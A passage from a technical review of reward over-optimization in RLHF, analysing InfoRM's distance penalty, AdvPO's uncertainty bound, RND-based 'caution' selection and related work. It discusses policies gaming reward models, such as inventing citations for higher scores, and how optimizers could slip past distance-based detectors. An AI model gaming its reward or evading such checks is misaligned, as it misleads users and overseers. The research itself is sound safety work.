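MOP stayed low throughout the runs with IBL, which Miao and colleagues cite as confirmation that the penalty reduces hacking. This is not independent evidence, because IBL rewards the policy for lowering the same distance that MOP compares with a threshold. MOP would fall even if the policy had only learned to hack in ways that keep the distance small. The GPT-4 labels and win rates, which both improved under IBL, are better evidence because the policy was not trained on them. The labels would not cover a new kind of exploit outside the three criteria, but such an exploit could still lower the win rates if GPT-4 recognized the answers as worse.

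Because IBL penalizes distance from the reference set, the optimizer favors exploits near that set if it can find any. With $\gamma = 0.1$, an exploit that raises the score by 2 points is still worth 0.5 points if it raises the distance by 15, and 1.9 points if it raises the distance by 1. The stable win rates suggest that, in a single pass through the training prompts, the policies found few such exploits that GPT-4 could recognize.

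That is a mild test because reinforcement learning finds only exploits that the policy already produces occasionally, and Miao and colleagues did not separately search for hacked responses with high scores and low distances. Beigi and colleagues trained an attacker to raise the score while evading a detector, but their detector was a classifier trained on examples of exploits, and they did not test the attacker against InfoRM's distance.

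## AdvPO: a bound on reward error from the reward model's last layer

Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses tend to be outliers, but a pattern in past runs doesn't guarantee a limit on how wrong a score can be at a given distance. A proven bound would be especially useful for a distance penalty because it would also cover the responses an optimizer finds. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound from the last layer of a reward model and uses it in a training method called AdvPO (adversarial policy optimization).

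They were the first to apply this argument to training real language models, but the mathematics comes from earlier work on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an action and receives the reward for that action only. In *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) computed the same quantity from a network's last layer and added it to the predicted reward, so that the algorithm would try actions with uncertain rewards. Preventing over-optimization requires subtracting the quantity instead. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that subtracting it protects a policy trained on human comparisons. They describe the subtraction as a penalty on rarely seen responses that lie off the manifold.

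### From an error in the weights to an error in the score

Most reward models end with a weighted sum. Everything before that step, called the encoder, turns a prompt and response into an embedding $e$. The last step applies a vector of weights $\hat\phi$ to get the score $\hat r = \hat\phi^\top e$. Suppose for now, as in the argument for IBL, that true reward is also a weighted sum of the same embedding, with unknown weights $\phi^*$. The error in the score is then $(\phi^*-\hat\phi)^\top e$.

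The training data restrict the weights more in some directions than in others. Zhang and colleagues summarize the data in the matrix

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the embeddings of all preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible. They argue that, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$(\phi^*-\hat\phi)^\top M\, (\phi^*-\hat\phi) \le b^2,$$

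where $b$ grows as $\delta$ shrinks. The error is also the inner product of $M^{1/2}(\phi^*-\hat\phi)$ and $M^{-1/2}e$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The first length is at most $b$, and the second is $\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$, so

$$|r^* - \hat r| \;\le\; b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e} + c.$$

The constant $c$ allows true reward to differ somewhat from a weighted sum. The square root is the response's *width*. It is quick to compute because $M^{-1}$ stays the same throughout the policy's training.

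For example, suppose 100 training responses have the embedding (2, 0) and one has the embedding (0, 2). If we ignore $\lambda$, then $M = \text{diag}(400, 4)$. A new response at (2, 0) has a width of $\sqrt{4/400} = 0.1$, and one at (0, 2) has a width of $\sqrt{4/4} = 1$. With $b = 2$, the first weight can be off by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 1, so the score can be off by at most 0.2 points for the response at (2, 0) and 2 points for the one at (0, 2). In this example, the width is one divided by the square root of the number of training responses at the same point.

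### How the width relates to Mahalanobis distance

Xu and colleagues call a length measured through a matrix in this way a Mahalanobis norm. If one coordinate of $e$ always equals 1 and $\lambda$ is negligible, the squared width is $(1+D^2)/n$, where $n$ is the number of training embeddings and $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance from their mean in the remaining coordinates. The width and $D$ then rank all responses identically. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the width also shrinks as the training set grows.

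Without a constant coordinate, the width measures distance from the origin instead of the mean, so it can be small where there are no data. With $M = \text{diag}(400, 4)$, a response at (−2, 0) has a width of 0.1, although nearly every training response is four units away, at (2, 0). A typicality alarm would flag this response, but its width is small because, if true reward is a weighted sum, the responses at (2, 0) determine the reward at (−2, 0) equally well. The width measures how well the data determine a score under that assumption, which can differ from how typical the response is.

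### Why an adaptive optimizer can't beat a valid bound

The probability $1-\delta$ applies to the weights, not to individual responses. With $\delta = 0.05$, there is a 5% chance that the training comparisons were misleading enough to put $\phi^*$ outside the allowed region. If $\phi^*$ is inside, the bound holds for every embedding at once, including any that an optimizer selects using the bound.

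Most statistical guarantees are weaker than this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) attaches an interval to each score with a conformal method, which uses held-out examples to determine how wide the intervals should be. The standard guarantee for such methods is that a chosen share of intervals, such as 95%, contain the right value when new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. At 95%, about five of the 100 responses to each prompt in best-of-100 sampling would have wrong intervals, and the selection would favor any of those with inflated scores.

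Now suppose an optimizer maximizes $\hat r - b\,w$, where $w$ is the width, and set $c$ aside. This quantity is never above true reward, so the optimizer can raise it only as far as true reward allows. Let $y$ be any other response that the optimizer could have chosen instead of its choice $\hat y$. Then

$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - b\,w(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y) - b\,w(y) \;\ge\; r^*(y) - 2b\,w(y).$$

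With $b = 2$, the chosen response is at most 0.4 points worse than any response of width 0.1. This guarantee doesn't depend on the chosen response's width, so it holds however the optimizer searched. An optimizer can exploit the penalty only if one of the bound's assumptions is false or the penalty's weight is less than $b$. However, the policy may pass over an excellent response of width 1, because the guarantee allows the chosen response to be up to 4 points worse.

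Zhu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a policy's average reward. They also give an example with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons people provide. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

### Which assumptions can fail

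The first assumption is that true reward is nearly linear in the embedding. Zhang and colleagues derive this for an infinitely wide network, in which training barely changes the features, and they bound the remaining departure from linearity by the constant $c$. They drop $c$ when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them. But the actual departure can be $+c$ for one response and $-c$ for another, and optimization will favor responses where it inflates the score.

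Over-optimization can occur even where the width is small. Along a fixed direction, the score and the penalty both grow in proportion to the length of $e$. With a first weight of 1.5 and $b = 2$, a response at (2, 0) has a score of 3 and a penalty of 0.2, while one at (20, 0) has a score of 30 and a penalty of 2. If the first coordinate stands for response length, this is the downturn that Gao and colleagues describe. The penalty doesn't prevent it, because the bound holds only if the trend continues. Reward models that normalize their last layer at least limit how far a policy can go along a direction.

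The second assumption is that the encoder is fixed. Real reward models have finite width, and developers usually train the encoder on the same comparisons as the final weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the features fixed only to simplify the analysis. Zhang and colleagues defend the infinite-width assumption by noting that other researchers have used similar assumptions successfully for language models, which is fairly weak support for a worst-case guarantee.

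A third problem is that AdvPO's matrix $M$ sums the outer products of individual embeddings, while people's choices depend only on the difference between two embeddings. Zhu and colleagues therefore build their matrix from differences. In their example, the two responses in a pair have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them provides information only about the second weight. After 100 copies of this pair, AdvPO would still give a response at (3, 0) a width of only 0.3, although no comparison has tested the first weight. This could happen in practice if a developer matched the lengths of the two responses in every pair to avoid length bias. The data would then contain responses of many lengths but no information about how to reward length.

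The last assumption is that $b$ is known. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for it, up to an unspecified constant. For 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and rewards between −5 and 5, the formula bounds the error in the difference in reward between two typical responses at about 1,900 points, multiplied by that constant. A penalty of this size would be useless, so Zhang and colleagues tuned $b$ instead, trying $b^2 = 1$, 5, 10 and 15. They chose the value that kept the width stable late in training and gave the highest average reward on validation prompts. A value chosen this way might be large enough, but the probability that it is large enough is no longer known.

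### Two responses with the same embedding

No choice of $b$ can make up for information that the encoder leaves out. Suppose two answers to a medical question differ only in that one cites a real study and the other an invented one, and the encoder does not represent this difference. Both answers have the embedding (2, 0), so they get the same score and the same width of 0.1. If their true rewards are 3 and 0, the score is wrong by at least 1.5 for one of them.

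Any shared score is off by at least 1.5 for one of the two answers, but the bound with $b = 2$ and no constant allows an error of only 0.2. Covering an error of 1.5 would require $b = 15$, and the penalty for a response at (0, 2) would then be 15 points. More data would make the mismatch worse, because with 100 times as many training responses, the width would fall to 0.01 and the error would still be at least 1.5.

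An optimizer can exploit this without a trade-off between score and distance. Suppose the policy gets a question that no study has addressed. An honest answer without a citation has the embedding (1, 0), a score of 1.5 and a true reward of 1.5. Inventing a study moves the answer to (2, 0) and raises the score to 3. With $b = 2$, the penalty rises only from 0.1 to 0.2, so the penalized score increases by 1.4 while the true reward falls from 1.5 to 0.

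Embeddings may rarely match exactly in a layer with thousands of numbers, but the argument only requires them to be close. Attackers have already altered unusual images so that image classifiers give them typical features.

### The max-min objective

AdvPO doesn't subtract $b\,w$ from each response's score. It looks for the allowed weights that are worst for the policy as a whole, and trains the policy to do well under those:

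$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\text{KL},$$

where $\phi$ ranges over the region $(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M(\phi-\hat\phi) \le b^2$. The responses $y$ come from the policy, and the reference responses $y_{\text{ref}}$ can be any acceptable answers, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. If $g$ is the policy's average embedding minus the average reference embedding, the inner minimum is

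$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

The penalty thus depends on how far the average has moved. Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty is never larger than the average of the individual penalties, because the length of an average vector is at most the average length.

Suppose $M = \text{diag}(400, 4)$, there are no reference responses, and a policy produces the embeddings (2, 2) and (2, −2) equally often. Each embedding has a width of about 1, so penalizing responses separately would give an average penalty of about $b$. AdvPO penalizes the average embedding, (2, 0), so its penalty is only $0.1b$. Penalizing the average embedding avoids the excess caution of IBL, InfoRM's distance penalty.

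The smaller penalty protects only against error in the average reward. With $b = 2$, the second weight can be off by 1, which would make one kind of response 2 points worse than its score and the other 2 points better. These errors cancel in the policy's average reward, but half of the users get a much worse answer than its score indicates.

AdvPO's penalty is zero when the policy's average embedding matches that of the reference responses, so subtracting their average plays the same role as subtracting the mean in Mahalanobis distance. Zhu and colleagues also subtract a reference vector, and suggest using the most common embedding in the data. Zhang and colleagues add that good reference responses pull the policy in a useful direction. This makes it harder to tell how much of AdvPO's success is due to the width.

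### Does the width track the error?

To measure the error directly, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers, as Gao and colleagues had done with a smaller one. It labelled pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (Anthropic HH) and from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Zhang and colleagues randomly mislabelled 30% of the pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the result. They then optimized a Llama-7B policy against that model for 1,500 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and left out the KL penalty to provoke severe over-optimization.

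On both datasets, the score kept rising while true reward, as measured by the large model, began to fall. The width generally rose as the two diverged. The final version of *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* reports correlations between the width and the reward gap of 0.984 on Anthropic HH and 0.994 on TL;DR. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, a common alternative, tracked the gap less well, with correlations of 0.787 and −0.594.

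These figures come from plotted curves, and averaging many responses into each point removes most of the scatter. For example, if the width rises by 0.3 for each point of error, the errors are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the widths of single responses also vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, then the correlation across single responses is only about 0.33. Averaging 1,000 responses into each plotted point raises it above 0.99. The result is therefore good evidence that the average width can serve as a warning sign for a training run, but much weaker evidence that the width identifies which responses have inflated scores.

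The width also did better than a similar method that Zhang and colleagues tried, a Gaussian process whose uncertainty about a response grows with the response's Euclidean distance from a sample of 2,000 training embeddings. On TL;DR, the Gaussian process would have given a false alarm, because its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when score and true reward still agreed. The width did not rise sharply over those steps.

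With AdvPO training in the same setup, true reward stayed high instead of collapsing. The width also stayed stable, but this is not independent evidence, just as a low MOP under IBL is not.

### Results with human preferences

In a second set of experiments, the reward model learned from the datasets' human labels, and training included a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders. When its verdicts conflicted or it gave a tie, three people decided by majority vote. The test used 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won, tied and lost.

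| AdvPO against | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| PPO with a width penalty on each response | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO beat every alternative, but on TL;DR the reference responses seem to have mattered more than the width. AdvPO led PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO also used reference responses. It also led its own version without reference responses by 57 points. The size of this effect is odd, because subtracting the score of a fixed reference response doesn't change which responses PPO should prefer. The references may have helped mainly by making training more stable.

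The comparison with PPO plus reference responses is therefore the best test of AdvPO's penalty. Over both datasets, AdvPO won 126 of these comparisons and lost 89, about 2.5 standard deviations from an even split. Penalizing the width on each response, without references, did similarly against plain PPO, with 117 wins and 84 losses. Both results suggest that penalizing the width helps, but much less than one would expect from AdvPO's 75% win rate on TL;DR.

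Zhang and colleagues did not test AdvPO without references against the penalty on each response, so it is unclear whether the less pessimistic objective leads to better policies. They also chose the final checkpoints differently. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which favors over-optimized policies if the reward model is wrong. For AdvPO, they also required that the width was not rising continuously. Part of AdvPO's lead may come from this extra check, which developers could also apply to ordinary PPO.

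### Work since AdvPO

Later methods use the uncertainty in different ways. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) builds a similar confidence set on a language model's last hidden state but, like Xu and colleagues, assumes the best case to explore. This makes sense when people can label the new responses, because their labels correct the inflated scores. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the max-min form and collects new preferences as the policy changes. Its confidence set contains whole reward models instead of last-layer weights, so new labels could in principle expose an invented citation that the original encoder missed.

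Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the hard limit on the weights with an imagined adversary that can choose any distribution of rewards but pays a KL cost for implausible ones. If the uncertainty about a reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the pessimistic reward is

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

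A Bayesian treatment of the last layer gives this kind of distribution, with $\sigma$ as its width. Squaring $\sigma$ changes the penalty's effect far from the data. With a first weight of 1.5, $\beta = 0.05$ and the earlier $M$, the penalty at (2, 0) is 0.1, the same as AdvPO's with $b = 1$. Past (30, 0), the squared penalty grows faster than the score, so a policy moving along the first axis would stop there, still fifteen times as far out as the training responses. Hahami and colleagues also stress that the penalty is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate it uses.

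*RewardUQ* (2026) tested such estimates on a fixed benchmark of human preferences. One of its four methods puts a Bayesian linear layer on top of a frozen encoder and computes essentially the same width as AdvPO, using a matrix built from differences. A method scored well if it assigned low uncertainty to comparisons it got right and high uncertainty to those it got wrong. The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks on the same kind of embedding scored higher when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

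Both of these methods improved considerably when the encoder came from a model already trained to predict preferences. With a general-purpose language model as the encoder, they did worse than methods that adjusted the whole network. This fits the problem with the invented citation, since a width computed from the last layer can reflect only what the encoder captures. *RewardUQ* did not include reinforcement learning, so its rankings apply to responses that no optimizer had selected.

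## Caution: prediction error as a distance in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling can test an uncertainty estimate on responses that an optimizer has selected, without training the policy further. Yu and colleagues ran such a test with *caution*, their name for best-of-N with a distance penalty based on prediction error. Caution has no proven error bound like the one behind AdvPO's widths, but it doesn't need a covariance matrix.

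### A bonus for novelty, turned into a penalty

Caution reverses a method for making game-playing agents explore. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* tested that method on Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent that learns only from rewards often fails to find even the first one, so the method adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens.

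A predictor network is trained on the screens the agent has seen to reproduce the output of a fixed network with random weights, and the bonus is the predictor's error. The bonus shrinks as the agent keeps returning to a screen. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the game's first level.

Prediction error can also be high for reasons other than novelty. If the predictor were trained to predict the next screen, an agent could collect bonuses forever by watching a television that shows static. A fixed target avoids this because its output depends only on the current screen. The target is also simple enough for the predictor to match in principle, so a high error usually means that the predictor was trained on few similar screens.

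A predictor that matched the target on every input would give no bonus even for new screens, but a test on handwritten digits suggested that ordinary training doesn't produce such a predictor. When a predictor was trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, its error on that digit fell as the number of examples grew.

Best-of-N never learns the true reward of an unfamiliar response, so caution subtracts the error instead of adding it.

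### How caution selects a response

Yu and colleagues' policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, and their reward model came from the OpenAssistant project (OASST). Caution works in four steps.

1. Sample responses from the policy to up to 5,000 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.
2. Run each response through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the resulting hidden state.
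3. Train the predictor to reproduce these hidden states. It has the same depth and width as the target but simpler layers.
4. For each new prompt, sample N responses, compute each one's reward $r$ and squared prediction error $a$, rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1 using a separate set of responses, and select the response with the best combination.

The predictor needs no human labels, and computing its error costs about as much as running the reward model.

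Yu and colleagues write the combination as $r - \lambda a$. In their experiments, however, $\lambda = 1$ means ignoring the reward completely, so the quantity they maximized was

$$(1-\lambda)\,r - \lambda\, a.$$

The paper gives $\lambda$ as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. Only 0.8 fits the main results, because 0.2 barely improved accuracy in the experiment that varied $\lambda$. At 0.8, one standard deviation of prediction error counts as much as four standard deviations of reward. Caution therefore selects mostly for typicality and uses the reward to choose among typical responses.

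### Accuracy with up to 512 samples

The true reward was whether the response gave the correct answer. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested on MATH-500, which contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
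|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Low prediction error alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

At N = 512, caution was 9.6 points more accurate than the reward model on GSM8K, 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 points on BigBench-Hard. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement on GSM8K, but this compares caution's peak of 82.6% with the reward model's 71.5% at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the relative improvement is 13.4%. If a developer chose the best N for each method, caution would be 3.3 points more accurate. Choosing N well requires problems with known answers, so caution is most useful to a developer who doesn't have any.

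Caution's accuracy on GSM8K ended 1.5 points below its peak, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with N. Some of that drop may be chance, because the peak is the highest of ten noisy measurements.

The gains on unfamiliar prompts are encouraging for selection but don't show that a tripwire would work on those prompts. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. If prediction errors on BigBench-Hard were all five standard deviations above those on GSM8K, best-of-N would still rank the responses the same way, but a threshold set on GSM8K would flag every one.

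### Why typicality alone did better on the harder sets

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, selecting for low prediction error without using the reward worked better than caution. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the reward model failed on problems much harder than its training data. It had learned to favor superficial signs of quality, such as detailed explanations, and these led it to wrong answers.

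The figures for BigBench-Hard support this explanation. At N = 1, all three rules return the same response, so the policy's accuracy was probably no higher than the reward model's peak of 17.3%. Selecting the highest-reward response out of 512 lowered accuracy to 1.7%, so high rewards indicated wrong answers. Giving such a reward any positive weight is likely to lower accuracy. Caution used a weight of only 0.2, and its accuracy was still half that of typicality alone.

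The BigBench-Hard result is therefore weak evidence on whether distance identifies the responses that a reward model overrates. It shows that typicality was a better guide than this reward model. A developer could not have learned this from the prediction errors and would have needed the correct answers to find that the best weight on the reward was zero. Majority voting, which samples many responses and returns the most common final answer, would be a useful comparison because it also favors typical answers and needs no reward model.

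Selecting for typicality alone also has limited benefit. It favors responses that resemble what the policy usually writes, so it would tend to pass over a rare correct solution to a problem the policy usually gets wrong.

### Exploits or missing answer markers?

The GSM8K prompt required the policy to end with its numerical answer after four hash signs. In the main example from Yu and colleagues, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does four times as much as David. Sarah does 400 pounds, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The correct answer is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. One response halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's and answered 50. The reward model ranked this response first out of 1,000, and caution ranked it 996th.

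The wrong response also lacked the hash signs. Yu and colleagues contrast it with a response that had the signs and correctly answered a question about hamsters and guinea pigs. The reward model ranked that response 976th out of 1,000, and caution ranked it first. The two responses differ in both correctness and format, so the example can't show which difference the predictor picked up. Yu and colleagues think the missing hash signs are the likely reason for the high prediction error. In two more pairs in their appendix, about a loan and about counting birds, the wrong response again lacks the signs and the correct one has them.

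They also note that on easy problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore the required format, and that selecting for typicality filters these out. This would raise accuracy only if the grader counts answers in the wrong format as wrong, in which case format alone could explain the whole improvement on GSM8K. Suppose 85% of responses with the marker are correct and every response without it counts as wrong. The reward model's 71.5% accuracy would then mean that 84% of its selections had the marker, and caution's 81.1% would mean that 95% did. In this example, caution scores higher without being any better at recognizing bad arithmetic.

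The same effect could explain the reward model's 1.7% on BigBench-Hard. Many of those tasks have only a few possible answers, so even guessing should score higher. The figure is probably so low because the reward model selected responses whose answers the grader couldn't read.

A simple control would be to discard all responses without the marker and then run ordinary best-of-N, but Yu and colleagues don't report this. If it reached about 81% on GSM8K, a one-line text search would work as well as the predictor. Ignoring an instruction is still a real failure, and the reward model did overrate those responses. But a detector that detects a missing marker may not detect a wrong calculation in the right format.

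### What the predictor should learn, and how well

Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network removed most of the benefit. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 for different weights on the prediction error.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
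| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Random features were enough to make agents explore Atari games, but two game screens from different rooms look different in almost any representation, while a correct and an incorrect solution can share nearly all their words. Yu and colleagues conclude that the features must capture what matters for the task. The result is also mild evidence that caution does more than check for the marker, since random features might be expected to register four hash signs too. The evidence would be stronger if the random network had produced a similar error for every response with the marker, but these accuracies can't show whether it did.

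The choice of weight matters less than the choice of features. Every weight from 0.6 upward gave about 80% accuracy or more, so a developer would not have to tune the weight precisely on problems like these.

Predictors that reproduced the features more accurately were worse detectors. A predictor with the same architecture as the reward model had a reconstruction error of 0.127, and its accuracy at N = 512 was 80.2% or 78.4%, depending on whether the word embeddings could change during training. Four simpler predictors had errors between 0.242 and 0.281 and accuracies between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger predictors also became good at reproducing the features of unusual responses, a problem the digit experiment had seemed to rule out.

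The paper did not report prediction errors on unusual responses separately, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. In random network distillation, the predictor can match the target in principle, so its error mostly reflects a lack of similar training examples. But a predictor with simpler layers might also be unable to reproduce the features of long or complicated responses, even after training on many of them. Caution would then penalize complexity as well as novelty, which would help against a reward model that overrates verbose answers but hurt on problems that need long solutions.

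Using more of the reward model's layers also seemed to help. Accuracy at the largest N was 77% with two layers and 84% with ten. This test used only 100 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about four points.

### The theorem and its linear setting

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector $y$ with $d$ coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is $\theta^{*\top} y$, and the weights $\theta^*$ lie in a subspace $V$ of much lower dimension. The reward model's weights $\hat\theta$ agree with $\theta^*$ inside $V$ but can be arbitrarily wrong outside it.

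The predictor and its target are also simple networks, and the predictor trains only on responses inside $V$. Training never changes the predictor's weights for components outside $V$, so they keep their random starting values and the predictor's output differs from the target's. If the networks are wide enough, the prediction error is roughly proportional to the response's distance from the subspace $V$, which plays the role of the manifold here.

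With a suitable penalty weight, the theorem states that for some constant $c > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(y_{\text{caution}}) - r^*(y_{\text{best-of-}N})\big] \;\ge\; c\sqrt{\log N}.$$

As N grows, the gap in reward between the best available response and the one selected using caution also becomes negligible relative to the best response's reward. This does not happen with ordinary best-of-N.

A two-coordinate example shows why. Let true reward be $y_1$ and the score be $y_1 + y_2$, with both coordinates independent and of variance 1. The best of 512 responses has an average true reward of about 3.04, but ordinary best-of-N gets only 2.15 because half of the score's variance is error. If we subtract $|y_2|$ from the score, the penalty exactly cancels the error for responses with a positive $y_2$ and leaves the other responses with scores below their true reward. The winner's true reward is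 then at least as high as that of the best of the roughly 256 responses with a positive $y_2$, which averages about 2.8.

As in the earlier example with normally distributed noise, true reward never falls in this setting. The 2.15 from ordinary best-of-N keeps growing with N, but more slowly than it could. So the theorem explains how a penalty can speed up improvement, but not how caution prevented a decline.

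The theorem and the experiments also differ in their training data. In the theorem, the predictor is never trained on the components where the reward model errs, even though the policy produces them all the time. In the experiments, the training responses came from the same policy as the candidates. A linear predictor trained on enough of those responses would match the target everywhere, so its error would be zero for every candidate. In practice, caution therefore depends on the predictor having limited data and capacity, which fits the finding that larger predictors detected less.

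### Limiting the whole distribution instead

Caution penalizes each response separately. The alternative that Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed limits how far the selected responses can move from the policy's usual distribution. Their method draws a response $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y)\cdot\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \nu}{\beta}\right\},$$

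where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's own probability of writing $y$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the limit, and $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the distribution that maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$ divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does.

Suppose one in 1,000 responses is an exploit that scores 10 and the rest score 0. Best-of-N with 8,192 samples would almost always return an exploit. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives $\nu = -0.99$, and the probability of returning an exploit rises only about elevenfold, to 1.1%, however many samples are available. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $\beta$, the expected true reward stays above a certain level as N grows, and that ordinary best-of-N has no such guarantee.

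The limit also applies to good responses. If the response with a score of 10 were excellent, the method would still return it only 1.1% of the time. Caution could return it almost every time if the response's features looked typical.

On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues' method beat best-of-N with a weak reward model but did worse than best-of-N with a strong one. They drew 8,192 samples from Mistral-7B and measured changes relative to that model's own accuracy. With the weak OASST reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 12.1%, while their method raised it by 4.2%. With ArmoRM, a much better reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 63.7% and their method raised it by 53.2%. Yu and colleagues also compared Huang and colleagues' method with caution on GSM8K and found that caution held up better as N grew. Combining the two did about as well as caution alone.

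### How much pressure 512 samples apply

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy* proves that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This bound is 5.2 for N = 512 and 10.0 for the 60,000 samples in the largest test by Gao and colleagues. These values can't be compared directly with those from reinforcement learning. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) note in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* that earlier work argues best-of-N gets almost as much reward as possible for a given KL divergence. A reinforcement learning run with a divergence of 5.2 may therefore have optimized the score less than best-of-N with N = 512.

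The more important limit is that best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the original policy. If the policy writes a particular exploit once in a million responses, a batch of 512 has about a 0.05% chance of containing it. Once that exploit has appeared and earned a high reward, reinforcement learning can make it the policy's usual response. Reinforcement learning can also reinforce partial versions until the policy produces an exploit it would never have written at the start. The LessWrong post *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* similarly warns that its own best-of-N experiments don't capture the dynamics of real training.

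Within that limit, caution was tested against an adaptive optimizer, since selection favored low prediction errors. The strongest test of the detector was the run that ignored the reward and returned the response with the lowest error out of 512. If the policy had often written wrong answers with unusually low errors, this run would have selected them. Accuracy on GSM8K was still 80.3%, only a point below its peak, so such answers were too rare among ordinary samples to lower accuracy much.

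That search could only choose among responses the policy had already written, whereas people who attack image detectors construct inputs to get a low distance. A policy in reinforcement learning could also gradually change its responses to lower the penalty. If the laundry response looked unusual only because it lacked the four hash signs, the policy could learn to add them and keep the wrong answer.

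## Whether distance from the training data predicts mis-scoring

InfoRM's penalty, AdvPO and caution all assume that a reward model makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses. Researchers can test this directly by taking responses that no optimizer has selected, moving them away from the training data, and checking how often the reward model still scores the better response higher.

### Scrambled summaries

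Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using an OpenAssistant reward model and pairs of summaries that people had compared. They inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with a chosen probability. At a probability of 25%, the phrase "whether this relationship can be fixed or not" in a prompt became "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not".

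Accuracy fell as the scrambling increased, and it fell more for scrambled responses than for scrambled prompts. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than expected, so the reward model seems to score a summary largely without regard to the text it summarizes. A fluent summary of the wrong text might therefore get a high score, even though its wording would be normal.

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of mis-scoring than it seems, because the labels record which of the two original summaries people preferred. Once most of the words are random, both summaries are bad, and even a careful reader couldn't tell which original people preferred.

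Confidence is more informative. In a reward model's scores, a 2-point gap between two responses implies an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is better, and the model is well calibrated if that is true about 88% of the time. On moderately scrambled responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. On heavily scrambled responses, confidence fell too and calibration was even better than on the originals, so the scores were most misleading at a moderate distance.

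### What an energy score measures

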